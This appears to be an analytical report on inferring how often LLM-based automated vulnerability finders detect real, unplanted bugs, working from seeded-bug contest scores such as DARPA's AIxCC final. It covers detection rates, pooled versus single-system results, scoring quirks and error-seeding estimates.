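# Estimating how often automated systems find real vulnerabilities from their scores in seeded-bug contests

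## Planted bugs, contest scores and the estimate forecasters want

In a seeded-bug contest, organisers deliberately put flaws into software, record where they are, and score automated systems on how many they find. The entrants, called cyber reasoning systems, find, prove and patch security flaws without human help, and recent ones rely heavily on large language models. People also use the scores outside the contests. A company may want to know how many flaws such a system would catch in its own code. A risk evaluator at an AI developer or government institute may want to know what the same system could do for an attacker, and a forecaster may have to estimate how many flaws it will find next year. All of them care about flaws that nobody planted, which the contest scores do not measure directly.

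### A count that nobody has

A software vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit, a definition close to the one in *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. For example, a program has a vulnerability if it copies a long file name into a space too short for it and overwrites adjacent memory. In this field, "bug" usually means the same thing. Nearly all such bugs are unplanted, meaning that developers introduced them by accident. An unplanted bug that the software's maintainers do not yet know about is a zero-day.

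Nobody knows how many unplanted bugs a sizeable real program contains. A typical vulnerability appears only on a few unusual inputs, and there are far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, does not solve the problem. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Bug Finders* that the task is undecidable in general, so tools have to approximate, and they miss some flaws and report others that do not exist. Even old, carefully reviewed code can contain undiscovered vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusual security.

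The Firefox browser shows how far off a guess can be. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a scan with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. A later scan with an early version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities. If all 271 were already there during the earlier scan and both scans covered the same code, neither of which is certain, the earlier scan found at most 22 of 293, or 7.5%. Nobody could have worked that out at the time, and the figure for the later scan is still unknown.

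Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is more hopeful. He calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The defects are surely finite, but their number can stay unknown, since an empty result looks the same whether the code is clean or the scanner is too weak.

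Most people want to know a system's detection rate, also called recall, which is the share of the bugs present that it finds within a stated budget of time and money. In target code, meaning the real, unseeded software the estimate is supposed to apply to, we can count the bugs a system finds, but we can't calculate the rate directly because we don't know how many bugs are present.

### Planting bugs to get a denominator

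In *LAVA* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues presented a method for testing bug-finding tools on planted bugs, which evaluators know are there. They objected that evaluators had been comparing tools by how many bugs each found, which ranks the tools but doesn't show what share of bugs they miss. Old, documented bugs were a poor substitute for planted ones because they were slow to collect and developers may already have tuned their tools on them. One team had needed about six months to assemble fourteen well-annotated examples.

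The LAVA team wrote software that adds bugs to a real program by making small edits to its source code. They wanted the bugs to be easy to produce in large numbers, to turn up at every stage of a program's run, and to sit inside realistic code. Each bug had to come with an input that triggers it, as evidence that it exists. They called it crucial that only a tiny fraction of inputs trigger each bug, since otherwise anyone who runs the program would stumble on it. With thousands of these bugs in eight programs, they could measure how many bugs a tool missed. Existing tools found just 2 percent of them, according to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*. The university also announced an open contest on the same principle, which later ran as Rode0day.

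Delaitre and colleagues, most of them at NIST, list three things that a test set needs: enough bugs for meaningful statistics, a known location for every bug (ground truth), and code that resembles what industry runs. They conclude that test sets with any two of these are easy to get, but sets with all three are out of reach. Planting bugs in real programs only partly solves this problem. The surrounding code is real and the list of planted bugs is complete, but the unplanted bugs in the same code remain uncounted.

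Suppose contest organisers plant 10 bugs in a small calendar program with 20,000 lines of code and give one system $500 of computing to search it. The system files 12 reports. Seven describe planted bugs, two describe unplanted bugs that the program's maintainers confirm, and three are false alarms.

### Four quantities from one scan

The detection rate on planted bugs is 7 out of 10, or 70%. It is the only one of the two detection rates that the organisers can calculate.

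The detection rate on unplanted bugs is 2/N, where N is the unknown number of unplanted bugs in the calendar program. If the program had only the two that were found, the rate is 100%; if it had 4, the rate is 50%; if it had 40, it is 5%. The scan results alone can't show which case is correct. Dividing the rate on unplanted bugs by the rate on planted ones gives the transfer ratio, which would be about 1.4, 0.7 and 0.07 in the three cases. A ratio of 1 would mean that planted bugs are, on the whole, as hard to find as unplanted ones.

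Yield is the number of confirmed new bugs per unit of effort or of code. In this example, it is two per project, one per 10,000 lines, or one per $250. Measuring yield doesn't require knowing N, which is why reports from the field, including the Firefox counts, are mostly yields. But yield depends on both the quality of the system and the state of the code. The same system will have a higher yield in neglected software than in software that somebody has just cleaned up. Its yield on one project can even fall from year to year while its detection rate rises, because earlier scans have left fewer bugs to find.

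Precision is the share of a system's reports that describe real vulnerabilities. In the calendar program, 9 of 12 reports do, so precision is 75%. But the organisers planted seven of those nine bugs. Without the planted bugs, 2 of the 5 remaining reports are real, so the maintainers of an unseeded calendar program would see precision closer to 40%. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of examined items that really contain a flaw. Delaitre and colleagues note that many test sets hold nearly equal numbers of flawed and repaired places in the code, so a tool that flags every one of them still reaches 50% precision, whereas only a small fraction of similar places in real software is vulnerable. They also found that precision was higher overall on artificial test cases than on two production Java programs.

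The three kinds of reader bring different questions to these figures.

| Quantity | Calendar program | Defender | Risk evaluator | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, planted bugs | 70% | Which of two tools did better on the same test? | Has this system improved on its predecessor? | What measured rate can I start from? |
| Detection rate, unplanted bugs | 2 of N | How much is left for an attacker after I fix what the system reports? | What share of the flaws in critical software could an attacker find with it? | How likely is the system to find any given real flaw? |
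| Yield | 2 per project; 1 per $250 | How many fixes does my budget buy? | How many fresh flaws could an attacker collect for a given sum? | How many confirmed bugs will a planned scan produce? |
| Precision | 75%, or 40% without the planted bugs | How much staff time will go on false reports? | Does an attacker need experts to sort the output? | How many announced findings will survive review? |

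People slide between the rows easily. A headline figure of 70% invites a defender to think that three bugs in ten remain in her own code, which is a claim about unplanted bugs and needs a transfer ratio that the contest did not measure. A risk evaluator can sometimes do without the detection rate altogether, since an attacker may need only one good bug and yield is then the better guide. For a forecaster the quantities fit together like this:

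expected yield on target code = unplanted bugs present × detection rate on planted bugs × transfer ratio

A contest supplies the middle term, for the contest's budget and the contest's kind of code.

### The contests

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the first large contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* describes the programs, all written for the contest, as small network services with novel protocols. Each had at least one memory flaw that its author had planted and could demonstrate with a working input. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that existed only for the contest, and entrants in the qualifying round received them as compiled binaries without source code. In that round, on 3 June 2015, 28 teams had 24 hours to examine 131 programs and found flaws in more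 than 99 of them, according to LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Seven teams went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where their machines attacked and defended 82 programs over 96 rounds without human help. DARPA (2016) confirmed that the winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. First prize was $2 million, according to DARPA's programme page, *CGC*.

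The three-quarters figure counts programs in which at least one of 28 teams found a bug within a day, so it is not the detection rate of any single system. It also depends on which bugs the organisers chose to plant. They had told the people writing the programs that excessively difficult ones would stop everyone and easy ones would measure nothing, and had asked for a range from challenging to beyond the state of the art. That is sensible for ranking entrants, but nobody chooses the difficulty of accidental bugs to separate good systems from bad ones. Existing tools found 2 percent of LAVA's bugs, and the gap between the two results suggests that the choice of planted bugs may matter a great deal, although the tools and programs differed as well.

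A team's points also did not equal the number of vulnerabilities it found. In the qualifying round, a team had to submit a repaired program along with a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program fail in a way that shows the flaw is real. Teams lost points if a repair slowed the program down or broke some of its functions, and the penalty rose more than in proportion to the damage. The list of planted bugs also missed some of the bugs in the programs, even though people who were thinking hard about flaws had written them from scratch. The entrants' machines detected and fixed "intended and unintended flaws", according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive.

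DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge or AIxCC (2023–2025), moved to real open-source projects written in C and Java. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), people made most of the planted bugs by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities. Some tasks required a full scan, which searches a whole code repository, and others a delta scan, which searches only the code that a given change touches. Entrants worked largely through harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to one part of the target. Harnesses are commonly used for fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted bugs and 18 that nobody had planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The calendar program example shows the same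 kind of result on a smaller scale, with one system.

### From a score to an estimate about target code

Getting from such a pair of counts to a figure for other software takes several inferences, and each can fail while the others hold.

A forecaster first needs to know what the score counts. A total may pool several systems, reward repairs and speed as well as discovery, and leave out any bug that no harness can reach. It also matters whether the score counts bugs or crashes, since one bug can cause many crashes. Zhang and colleagues report that Lacrosse, a finalist in AIxCC, submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single planted bug.

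With a clean count, an evaluator can try to estimate how many real bugs remain. If unplanted bugs were as easy to find as planted ones, the two found in the calendar program would be about 70% of the total, which would put N near 3 and leave one bug still hidden. The estimate depends on that assumption, so the next step is to examine how planted bugs differ from real ones in kind and difficulty, and how this affects the transfer ratio.

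Past vulnerabilities offer a partial check. They are real and their locations are known, so we can calculate the fraction that a system detects. However, that fraction covers only bugs that somebody has already found. *LAVA* also raises the worry that tools are tuned on public bugs, and this worry is stronger for language models, which may have read about those bugs in training.

The report then treats false alarms separately, because precision measured in code where flaws are common will not hold in code where they are rare. Next, it covers what automated systems have found in code with no planted bugs. Those findings are evidence about the target code itself, but they give only the number of flaws found, so the detection rate remains unknown.

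A forecaster has to combine all this into a probability for an event or an interval for a quantity, such as the number of confirmed bugs that a particular system will find in a given set of projects on a fixed budget. Once the scan is over, anyone can compare the forecast with the count. Over many forecasts, these comparisons measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

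## What the AIxCC detection rate counts

Seven systems in the AIxCC final together found 54 of 63 planted bugs, or 86%. That figure should not be used directly as the detection rate on planted bugs in the formula for expected yield, because no single system reached it, the challenges came with a good deal of help, and the organisers' rules decided what counted as a bug.

### How the final ran

The scored round began on 26 June 2025, after three unscored rehearsals. The seven finalist teams then lost access to their systems, which ran unattended for 142.7 hours, or almost six days. The organisers released the work in seven batches, and each system had to handle everything in a batch at the same time.

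Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest repository was libexif, an image library with 16,000 lines of code, and the largest was Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million. Sixteen challenges were full scans and 32 were delta scans, but the bugs split almost evenly, with 33 in full scans and 30 in delta scans. At least eight challenges held no planted bug, so systems could find only unplanted ones there. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer counted six planted bugs across four of the five curl challenges and wondered whether the lack of any in the fifth was a flaw on the contest's website or a trick question.

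For each challenge, a system received source code, a deadline, and tools for building the program and running its harnesses. To claim a bug, it submitted an input and named the harness that should receive it. The organisers ran the harness on that input and accepted the claim if the program crashed reproducibly. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". A flaw did not count as a find if no harness could reach it, however serious it was, or if the system described it correctly but could not trigger it.

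The organisers knew what they had planted, but they settled the list of distinct bugs only after the round. They pooled the proofs from all seven systems with their own, worked out which ones triggered the same flaw, and counted each group as one vulnerability. The totals depend on that grouping. Five of the 63 bugs are overflows in a single function of shadowsocks-libev, a proxy program, and differ only by line number. Someone else could reasonably count them as one bug, and some of the systems fixed all five with a single patch.

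The rules also barred teams from comparing the challenge code with the public original, a shortcut that would have exposed the planted edits. So the systems had to find the bugs by analysing the program, as they would when searching for real vulnerabilities.

### 77%, 86% and 37%

The first public figure, which programme manager Andrew Carney gave at the award ceremony in August 2025, was 54 of 70 bugs found, or 77% (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA later corrected the total to 63 but left the number found at 54, which raised the rate to 86%. So no system had found any of the seven bugs removed from the total.

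In its correction, DARPA mentions only a "further review" and doesn't explain why it removed the seven bugs. They may have belonged to five challenges that had no harnesses and earned no points. Carney's slides give a total of 53 challenges, while Zhang and colleagues place the 63 remaining bugs in 48. The slides also give 28 repositories instead of 24, which is consistent with this explanation because four of the five projects without harnesses appear nowhere else in the final. If this guess is right, the 86% rate covers only bugs that a system could prove with the harnesses it had, while the 77% rate counts some bugs without harnesses as misses. The lower rate would then be the better starting point for a company whose code has no harnesses, though even that may be too high.

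"Planted" is also slightly inaccurate for the 63, because Zhang and colleagues say that a small number were genuine zero-days. The organisers either came across these while building the challenges or took them from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings. OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, so a fuzzer had already found the bugs taken from it. All the final's challenges used its tooling. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 63 were genuine. A small number can't change the total much, but it does mean that the 86% isn't a rate on purely artificial flaws.

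In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 of 59 planted bugs, or 37%. DARPA (2024) describes that round as a test of nearly 40 systems on five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. The rise from 37% to 86% is too large to be luck, but it doesn't measure how much the technology improved, because the contest also changed. The final used different projects and bugs, and teams set up their own machines in the cloud instead of running their systems in a tightly constrained sandbox. Carney lists delta scans only for the final. The drop from nearly 40 systems to seven, however, should have lowered the detection rate, because a larger pool ought to find more bugs.

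Language models also had a year to improve in between. Carney names o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, among the models the finalists used most. A forecaster who extends the trend between the two percentages to newer models is extrapolating the organisers' choices as well as the systems' progress.

### Pooled and single-system rates

The total of 54 includes every planted bug that at least one of the seven systems proved. A company that installs one of these systems will get only that system's detection rate. The FuzzingBrain team, which finished fourth, reports finding 28 vulnerabilities, six of them zero-days. If the other 22 were all among the 63 planted bugs, its system's detection rate on those bugs was 35%, less than half the headline figure.

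The organisers' records support this. For each team, Zhang and colleagues give the number of proofs that counted, with duplicates removed, and the share that were correct. Multiplying the two gives the number of distinct bugs the system proved. For FuzzingBrain the result is 35 × 80% = 28, which matches the team's own count, so these totals evidently include unplanted bugs. For Buttercup, which came second, 31 × 90.3% also gives 28, the number of finds that Trail of Bits (2025) reports for its system.

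| Team, in order of final rank | Bugs proved, planted and unplanted | As a share of 63 | Discovery points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 68% | 79.6 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 44% | 52.4 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 54% | 54.3 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 44% | 52.3 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 44% | 47.8 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 65% | 70.1 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 2% | 1.5 | 9.6 |

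The percentages in the table are upper limits, since they count every find as a planted bug. For FuzzingBrain the limit is 44% and the actual rate is 35%. Carney credited Team Atlanta with the most real-world vulnerabilities of any team, which means at least six if the organisers accepted FuzzingBrain's six. Team Atlanta would then have found at most 37 planted bugs, or 59%. So the best single systems found perhaps 60% of the planted bugs, and a typical one around 40%.

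Lacrosse's row is odd because Zhang and colleagues say that every team found at least one zero-day, but also that Lacrosse's whole output was proofs for one of the 63 counted bugs. These claims can both be true if that bug was one of the genuine ones on the organisers' list. The point is minor, but it shows that even the official records didn't clearly separate planted bugs from unplanted ones.

A single system's detection rate can't be calculated from the pooled rate alone, because it also depends on how much the systems' finds overlap. If the six systems other than Lacrosse had each independently found a random 35% of the bugs, together they would have found 1 − 0.65⁶, or 92%. The actual pooled rate was only 86%, even though some systems almost certainly found more than 35%, so the systems must have tended to find and miss the same bugs. A forecaster who knew only the 86% and assumed independence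 would estimate 28% per system, which is too low for FuzzingBrain and much too low for the leaders.

The pooled figure suits an organisation that can run several different systems on the same code and merge the results. For a single system, 35% to 60% is a better starting point. An evaluator estimating what attackers in general could find may also want the pooled figure, since different attackers will use different tools.

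### How much 63 bugs can tell us

Even as a pooled rate, 54 of 63 comes from a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put error bars on a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of bugs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 54/63 and n = 63, it runs from 75% to 92%. For FuzzingBrain's 22 of 63, it runs from 24% to 47%. The semifinal's 22 of 59 gives 26% to 50%, which is why chance can't explain the rise to 86%.

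The formula assumes that the 63 bugs are independent draws, but they clearly aren't. Seven of the 24 repositories contained none of them. Wireshark had 12, and the Java libraries pdfbox and poi had 9 and 7, so these three projects held 44% of the total. A system that can't build Wireshark can miss up to 12 bugs for that one reason.

The misses cluster in the same way. Nine bugs were missed by all seven systems, and Zhang and colleagues describe most of them. Two are in curl, where a triggering input has to survive several steps of encryption or encoding. Five more are in Java and have more or less a single cause, since all of them seem to belong to one pdfbox harness. The bugs behind that harness make the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer hits the easiest hang, it keeps hitting it and never reaches the deeper bugs. Different hangs also look nearly identical from outside, so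 a system that sorts crashes by appearance groups them together.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the results for two bugs in the same project, and m is a weighted average of bugs per project, calculated as the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts. For the final, m is 403/63, or 6.4. Nobody has published ρ. If we assume it is 0.2, the design effect would be about 2.1. The 63 bugs would then provide as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 69% to 94%.

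The two intervals describe how much the detection rate might have varied if the same organisers had planted another 63 bugs in the same way and run the same seven systems. They don't cover how far the rate would shift on someone else's code with bugs that nobody planted, which is what most users want to know and is very likely a larger uncertainty.

### Why points are a poor proxy

News reports and team pages often quote the final score, which is even less like a detection rate. A proof of vulnerability was worth up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Both values fell steadily during the challenge, reaching half at the deadline. A team could earn more by correctly bundling its findings, for example by stating which patch fixed which bug. The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy factor, which mainly lowered the scores of teams with many wrong submissions.

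Suppose two systems each find the same bug. One submits a proof and a patch right away and bundles them, which earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. The other submits a proof just before the deadline, has no patch, and earns 1 point. The first system scores 12 times as many points as the second, even though their detection rates are identical.

In the AIxCC final, 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 bugs, two fewer than the winner, but finished sixth with about a quarter of the winner's points. According to Zhang and colleagues, it lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission code. Ranked by total score, it falls well below Trail of Bits, which proved 28 bugs.

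The discovery points on their own are more useful. Each proof earned between 1 and 2 points, so the number of bugs proved is between half the discovery points and the full number. The systems tended to submit proofs as soon as they had them, so the actual count is near the lower end. Dividing the discovery points by 1.8 gives a figure within four bugs of the correct count for all seven systems. That divisor comes from this one final, and a contest with different deadlines would need its own.

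Much of the ranking also depended on which systems broke down. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability, and Team Atlanta, which won, writes that the contest "demanded extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches". Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven batches, probably because of Wireshark, whose 47 harnesses needed about a terabyte of disk space once built. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, and Shellphish had set its language-model budget incorrectly. Even Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge from poi, which contained seven bugs.

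These outages lowered the detection rates as well as the scores, because a system that stops halfway through finds nothing in the second half. The single-system rates therefore describe a six-day run over two dozen unfamiliar projects in which nobody was allowed to restart a crashed machine. A company that scans its own code has engineers who would notice a full disk within the hour, and for that reason alone it might find more than 35% or 40% of the same bugs. It is hard to say how many more, because according to Zhang and colleagues the logs are too sparse to distinguish a missing capability from an outage.

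### What the contest supplied

Other conditions made the task easier than it would be in the field, and the supplied harnesses were probably the most important. The 24 repositories came with 301 harnesses and scripts that built everything, so someone had already decided which parts of each program to test and written the code to test them. Much real software has no harnesses, and a person or the system has to write them before the search can begin. The final included five challenges without harnesses, but DARPA treated them as unscored research, so the contest gives no detection rate for such code. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems among the things a future contest could test.

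Delta scans gave systems a code change to review, which narrowed the search for the bug. In the scans that contained a bug, the change was between 163 and 1,407 lines long, even when the repository had hundreds of thousands of lines. The bug could be older than the change, but it had to be triggerable only after the change was made.

The pointer seems to have mattered most for the harder bugs. Of the 22 bugs that the systems solved and a plain fuzzing baseline did not, 15 were in delta scans. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for this. Two teams had also built traditional fuzzers that steer towards changed code, but these found no delta-scan bugs that the other systems missed.

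The contrast is weaker across the whole set of bugs. If the five Java misses were all in the pdfbox full scan, as they seem to have been, the systems together found 26 to 28 of the 30 delta-scan bugs (about 87% to 93%) and 26 to 28 of the 33 full-scan bugs (about 79% to 85%). The samples are far too small to say much about the difference. These are again pooled rates, and a single system might depend on the pointer more.

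A company that checks each new code change before release is doing delta scans, so the delta-scan part of the result fits its situation fairly well. Someone searching ten-year-old code for old mistakes is doing a full scan and should give less weight to the systems' success on the harder bugs.

During the round, the organisers also sent the systems 13 reports of possible vulnerabilities to assess, eight of which were accurate. Teams used the reports as leads. Five teams also started with test inputs they had gathered from public sources, which is much harder to do for private code than for well-known open-source projects.

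Finally, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and none used up either budget. Total spending ranged from $7,800 for Lacrosse to $103,300 for Team Atlanta. Across the 48 scored challenges, Team Atlanta spent an average of about $2,150 per challenge and Theori about $660. Zhang and colleagues note that individual developers and small teams need a system that runs on one machine at minimal cost. No one has published how much the detection rates fall with a smaller budget.

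DARPA also advertises an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Carney defines a task as any successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle, so this is not the cost of finding a bug. He gives total spending as $359,000, which at $152 each would cover about 2,360 successes. That is more than ten times the 203 correct proofs in the table above, so the average presumably includes duplicates. Dividing the $359,000 by the 72 distinct bugs DARPA announced, 54 planted and 18 unplanted, gives about $5,000 per bug. That figure includes the cost of patching and of seven systems often finding the same bugs.

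### Findable bugs that the systems lost

Some of the planted bugs were easy enough to find, but systems missed them for mundane reasons. Zhang and colleagues identified a number of these cases by comparing the contest results with what plain fuzzing found under laboratory conditions.

Several problems began with the build. One libavif challenge used an unusual fuzzing setup that broke the systems' start-up routines. The pdfbox challenges included their own copy of Jazzer, the standard fuzzer for Java, which replaced the version the systems had installed.

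Teams also lost detections because of sanitizers, which are checkers that developers build into a program to stop it and report errors that might otherwise pass unnoticed. The planted bug in dav1d, a video decoder, was an integer overflow, which the most widely used memory checker does not detect. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the bug correctly.

In systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, one bug crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input up to 100 times, but systems that tested their own proofs only once got no crash and discarded valid ones.

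Deduplication, the step in which a system decides which of its crashes share a cause, can also lower the number of bugs it is credited with finding. All the teams did this to avoid sending the organisers many repeats. The organisers counted five overflows in shadowsocks-libev, but methods that compared crashes by function or by general similarity grouped them as one bug, so a system could trigger all five and get credit for one. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose, since one report is arguably better than five for a maintainer who fixes the whole function anyway.

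A detection rate therefore reflects both how well a system finds bugs and how well it copes with each project's peculiarities. Engineers who use a system on one codebase for a long time can permanently fix the problems that codebase's peculiarities cause. New peculiarities will keep turning up when a system is run across hundreds of unfamiliar projects, and the contest's rates may even overstate how well it would do there, since every contest project followed OSS-Fuzz conventions at least loosely.

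### Unplanted bugs found in the final

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted, and here the sources give three different totals.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 | Real vulnerabilities announced with the results, 6 in C and 12 in Java |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | Distinct vulnerabilities in 10 projects, from the competition's records |
| Woeste | 27 | Issues that outside engineers reproduced before reporting them to maintainers |

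DARPA announced the earliest figure, 18, while it was still reporting the bugs to the projects. That figure includes one flaw in systemd that the maintainers had found and patched in parallel. Zhang and colleagues worked later, with access to the full competition database. Woeste gives the highest count in *Hack to the Future*, an article for the Open Source Security Foundation. She works for OSTIF, a non-profit that took on closing out these bugs, and reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidate issues.

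No source lists the bugs side by side, so we can't say exactly how the totals relate. We would expect growth like that from 18 to 25 as people work through a backlog of crashes. The difference between 25 and 27 could come from what is being counted, because two "issues" may share one underlying vulnerability, or the same flaw may have turned up in two challenges built from the same repository. The sources also differ on the number of affected projects, as Woeste names six and Zhang and colleagues count ten.

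It matters more to a forecaster that none of the three figures is a count of vulnerabilities that maintainers accepted. Woeste says that the projects do not regard some of the 27 as security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, for instance, tell users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so they do not consider a bug that only raises an exception a vulnerability. Code changes had removed others before the engineers got to them, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one that the project had not yet fixed. She gives no total for what remained. The safest summary is that the systems found about 25 reproducible unplanted bugs, of which a smaller, unpublished number are security vulnerabilities.

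The yield per line of code also depends on how the lines are counted. DARPA says the systems analysed more than 54 million lines, but several challenges often shared a repository, and Wireshark alone had seven. The 24 repositories contain only about 9.6 million distinct lines in their main languages, excluding comments and blanks. Twenty-five bugs is roughly one per 2 million lines by the first count and one per 385,000 by the second. The second rate is the better one to apply to a new codebase, provided the codebase has harnesses and the user can pay for several systems at once.

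Most of these unplanted bugs were found by more than one team, including four of FuzzingBrain's six zero-days. As with the planted bugs, a single system found only part of the pooled total, so a forecast for one system has to scale the pooled yield down to that system's share.

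## Estimating how many real bugs remain from how many planted ones were found

The systems in the AIxCC final missed one planted bug in seven, so they presumably missed some unplanted bugs too. The simplest way to estimate how many is to assume they missed the same share of both kinds. Engineers call this method error seeding or fault seeding and usually credit it to Harlan Mills, who worked on software at IBM in the early 1970s.

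### The error-seeding estimate

In the procedure that Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, describes, someone plants S bugs in a program without telling the testers. After some time the testers have found s of the planted bugs and n others. The fraction s/S measures how effective the testing has been so far. If unplanted bugs are just as easy to find, the testers have found the same fraction of those. With N as the unknown number of unplanted bugs,

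n / N ≈ s / S, so N ≈ n × S / s

The number of unplanted bugs still hidden is N − n, which equals n × (S − s) / s. In the AIxCC final, S − s is 9 and s is 54, so the formula predicts one hidden unplanted bug for every six that the systems found. The three published counts of unplanted bugs found, 18, 25 and 27, give totals of about 21, 29 and 32. That leaves three to five bugs hidden in 24 repositories and 9.6 million lines of code.

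That estimate leaves remarkably few real bugs undiscovered, and sampling error does little to change it. The wider of the two intervals for the pooled detection rate, which allows for clustering, ran from 69% to 94%. Dividing the 25 finds by those rates gives totals of 27 to 36 real bugs. The organisers' count of planted bugs matters about as much. Using the 70 that Carney announced, instead of the corrected 63, raises the number of real bugs left from 3–5 to 5–8.

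Both adjustments still assume that planted and real bugs are equally easy to find. Cameron acknowledges that the result holds for real bugs only if the planted ones are representative of them. The contest also departed from his procedure because the entrants knew that bugs had been planted. They had three rehearsals on challenges that mirrored the scored ones, so they could tune their systems to the kind of bug the organisers tended to plant.

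### Checking the estimate against other finds

One way to check the estimate is to calculate it from a single system's results and compare it with what all the systems found. FuzzingBrain proved six unplanted bugs and, if its remaining finds were all on the organisers' list, 22 planted ones. Error seeding then gives 6 × 63 / 22, or about 17 unplanted bugs in all the contest code. But the seven systems together proved 25, so the estimate is too low by at least eight.

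Zhang and colleagues chart every team's unplanted finds, so the exercise can be repeated. Subtracting those finds from a team's total gives the number of planted bugs it found.

| Team | Planted bugs proved | Unplanted bugs proved | Estimated unplanted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 33 | 10 | 19 |
| Trail of Bits | 20 | 8 | 25 |
| Theori | 27 | 7 | 16 |
| FuzzingBrain | 22 | 6 | 17 |
| Shellphish | 21 | 7 | 21 |
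| 42-b3yond-6ug | 31 | 10 | 20 |

Lacrosse found one unplanted bug and no planted ones, so it has no estimate. Five of the other six have estimates below 25, and the sixth only just reaches 25. Chance could explain some of the shortfall, since each estimate is based on ten or fewer unplanted finds. Still, if unplanted bugs were as easy to find as planted ones, some of the estimates should be well above 25.

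The same figures give a rough upper limit on the transfer ratio. The six systems found an average of eight unplanted bugs each. At least 25 existed, so their average detection rate on unplanted bugs was at most 32%, compared with 41% on planted ones. For a single system in this contest, the ratio was no higher than about 0.8. It may have been far lower, because the rate was 32% only if the seven systems together found every unplanted bug.

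Vulnerabilities disclosed after the contest provide an independent check on the estimate. Every challenge used a dated copy of the project's code. Most of the curl challenges, for example, used code from December 2024, and the OpenSSL challenge used code from 1 May 2025. If a flaw disclosed today was already in the contest copy, all seven systems missed it. Six such flaws across the 24 repositories would rule out the estimate of "three to five".

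The curl project alone may have supplied them. The seven systems proved three unplanted bugs in curl. According to *AIxCC curl details*, by October 2025 the security firm ZeroPath had sent the project a list of more than 600 potential issues in its current code. The maintainer warns that such tools are not always right and that an issue need not be a vulnerability. But if only one in a hundred were a vulnerability already present in the contest copy, that would make six in one project. The maintainer also sees no reason why other projects of similar size should have fewer issues.

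The Log4j challenge is an even clearer example because its code dates from July 2013. Log4j's developers have had twelve years to fix mistakes in it, and every real flaw they fixed was an unplanted bug in the contest copy. None of the 25 unplanted bugs found was in Log4j.

The estimate can fairly be read as covering only bugs that crash one of the supplied harnesses, and Log4j had just one harness. On that reading, neither the curl list nor Log4j's history refutes it. However, few people who ask how many vulnerabilities remain in a program mean only the ones these harnesses can reach.

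### Why the contest data cannot settle the total

The obvious repair is to put the transfer ratio, k, into the formula:

N ≈ n / (k × s / S)

With k = 1, this is Mills's formula. A ratio of 0.1 means that unplanted bugs are one tenth as likely to be found as planted ones, so each unplanted bug found represents ten times as many as it would under Mills's formula.

| Transfer ratio k | Total from 18 finds | Total from 25 finds | Total from 27 finds |
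|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 29 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 58 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 210 | 292 | 315 |

The same contest result is therefore compatible with four remaining bugs or with more than 260, because N and k enter the calculation only as a product. The expected number of unplanted finds is N × k × s/S, so 25 finds imply that N × k is about 29. On average, a program with 29 easy bugs would produce the same count as one with 292 bugs that are ten times harder to find.

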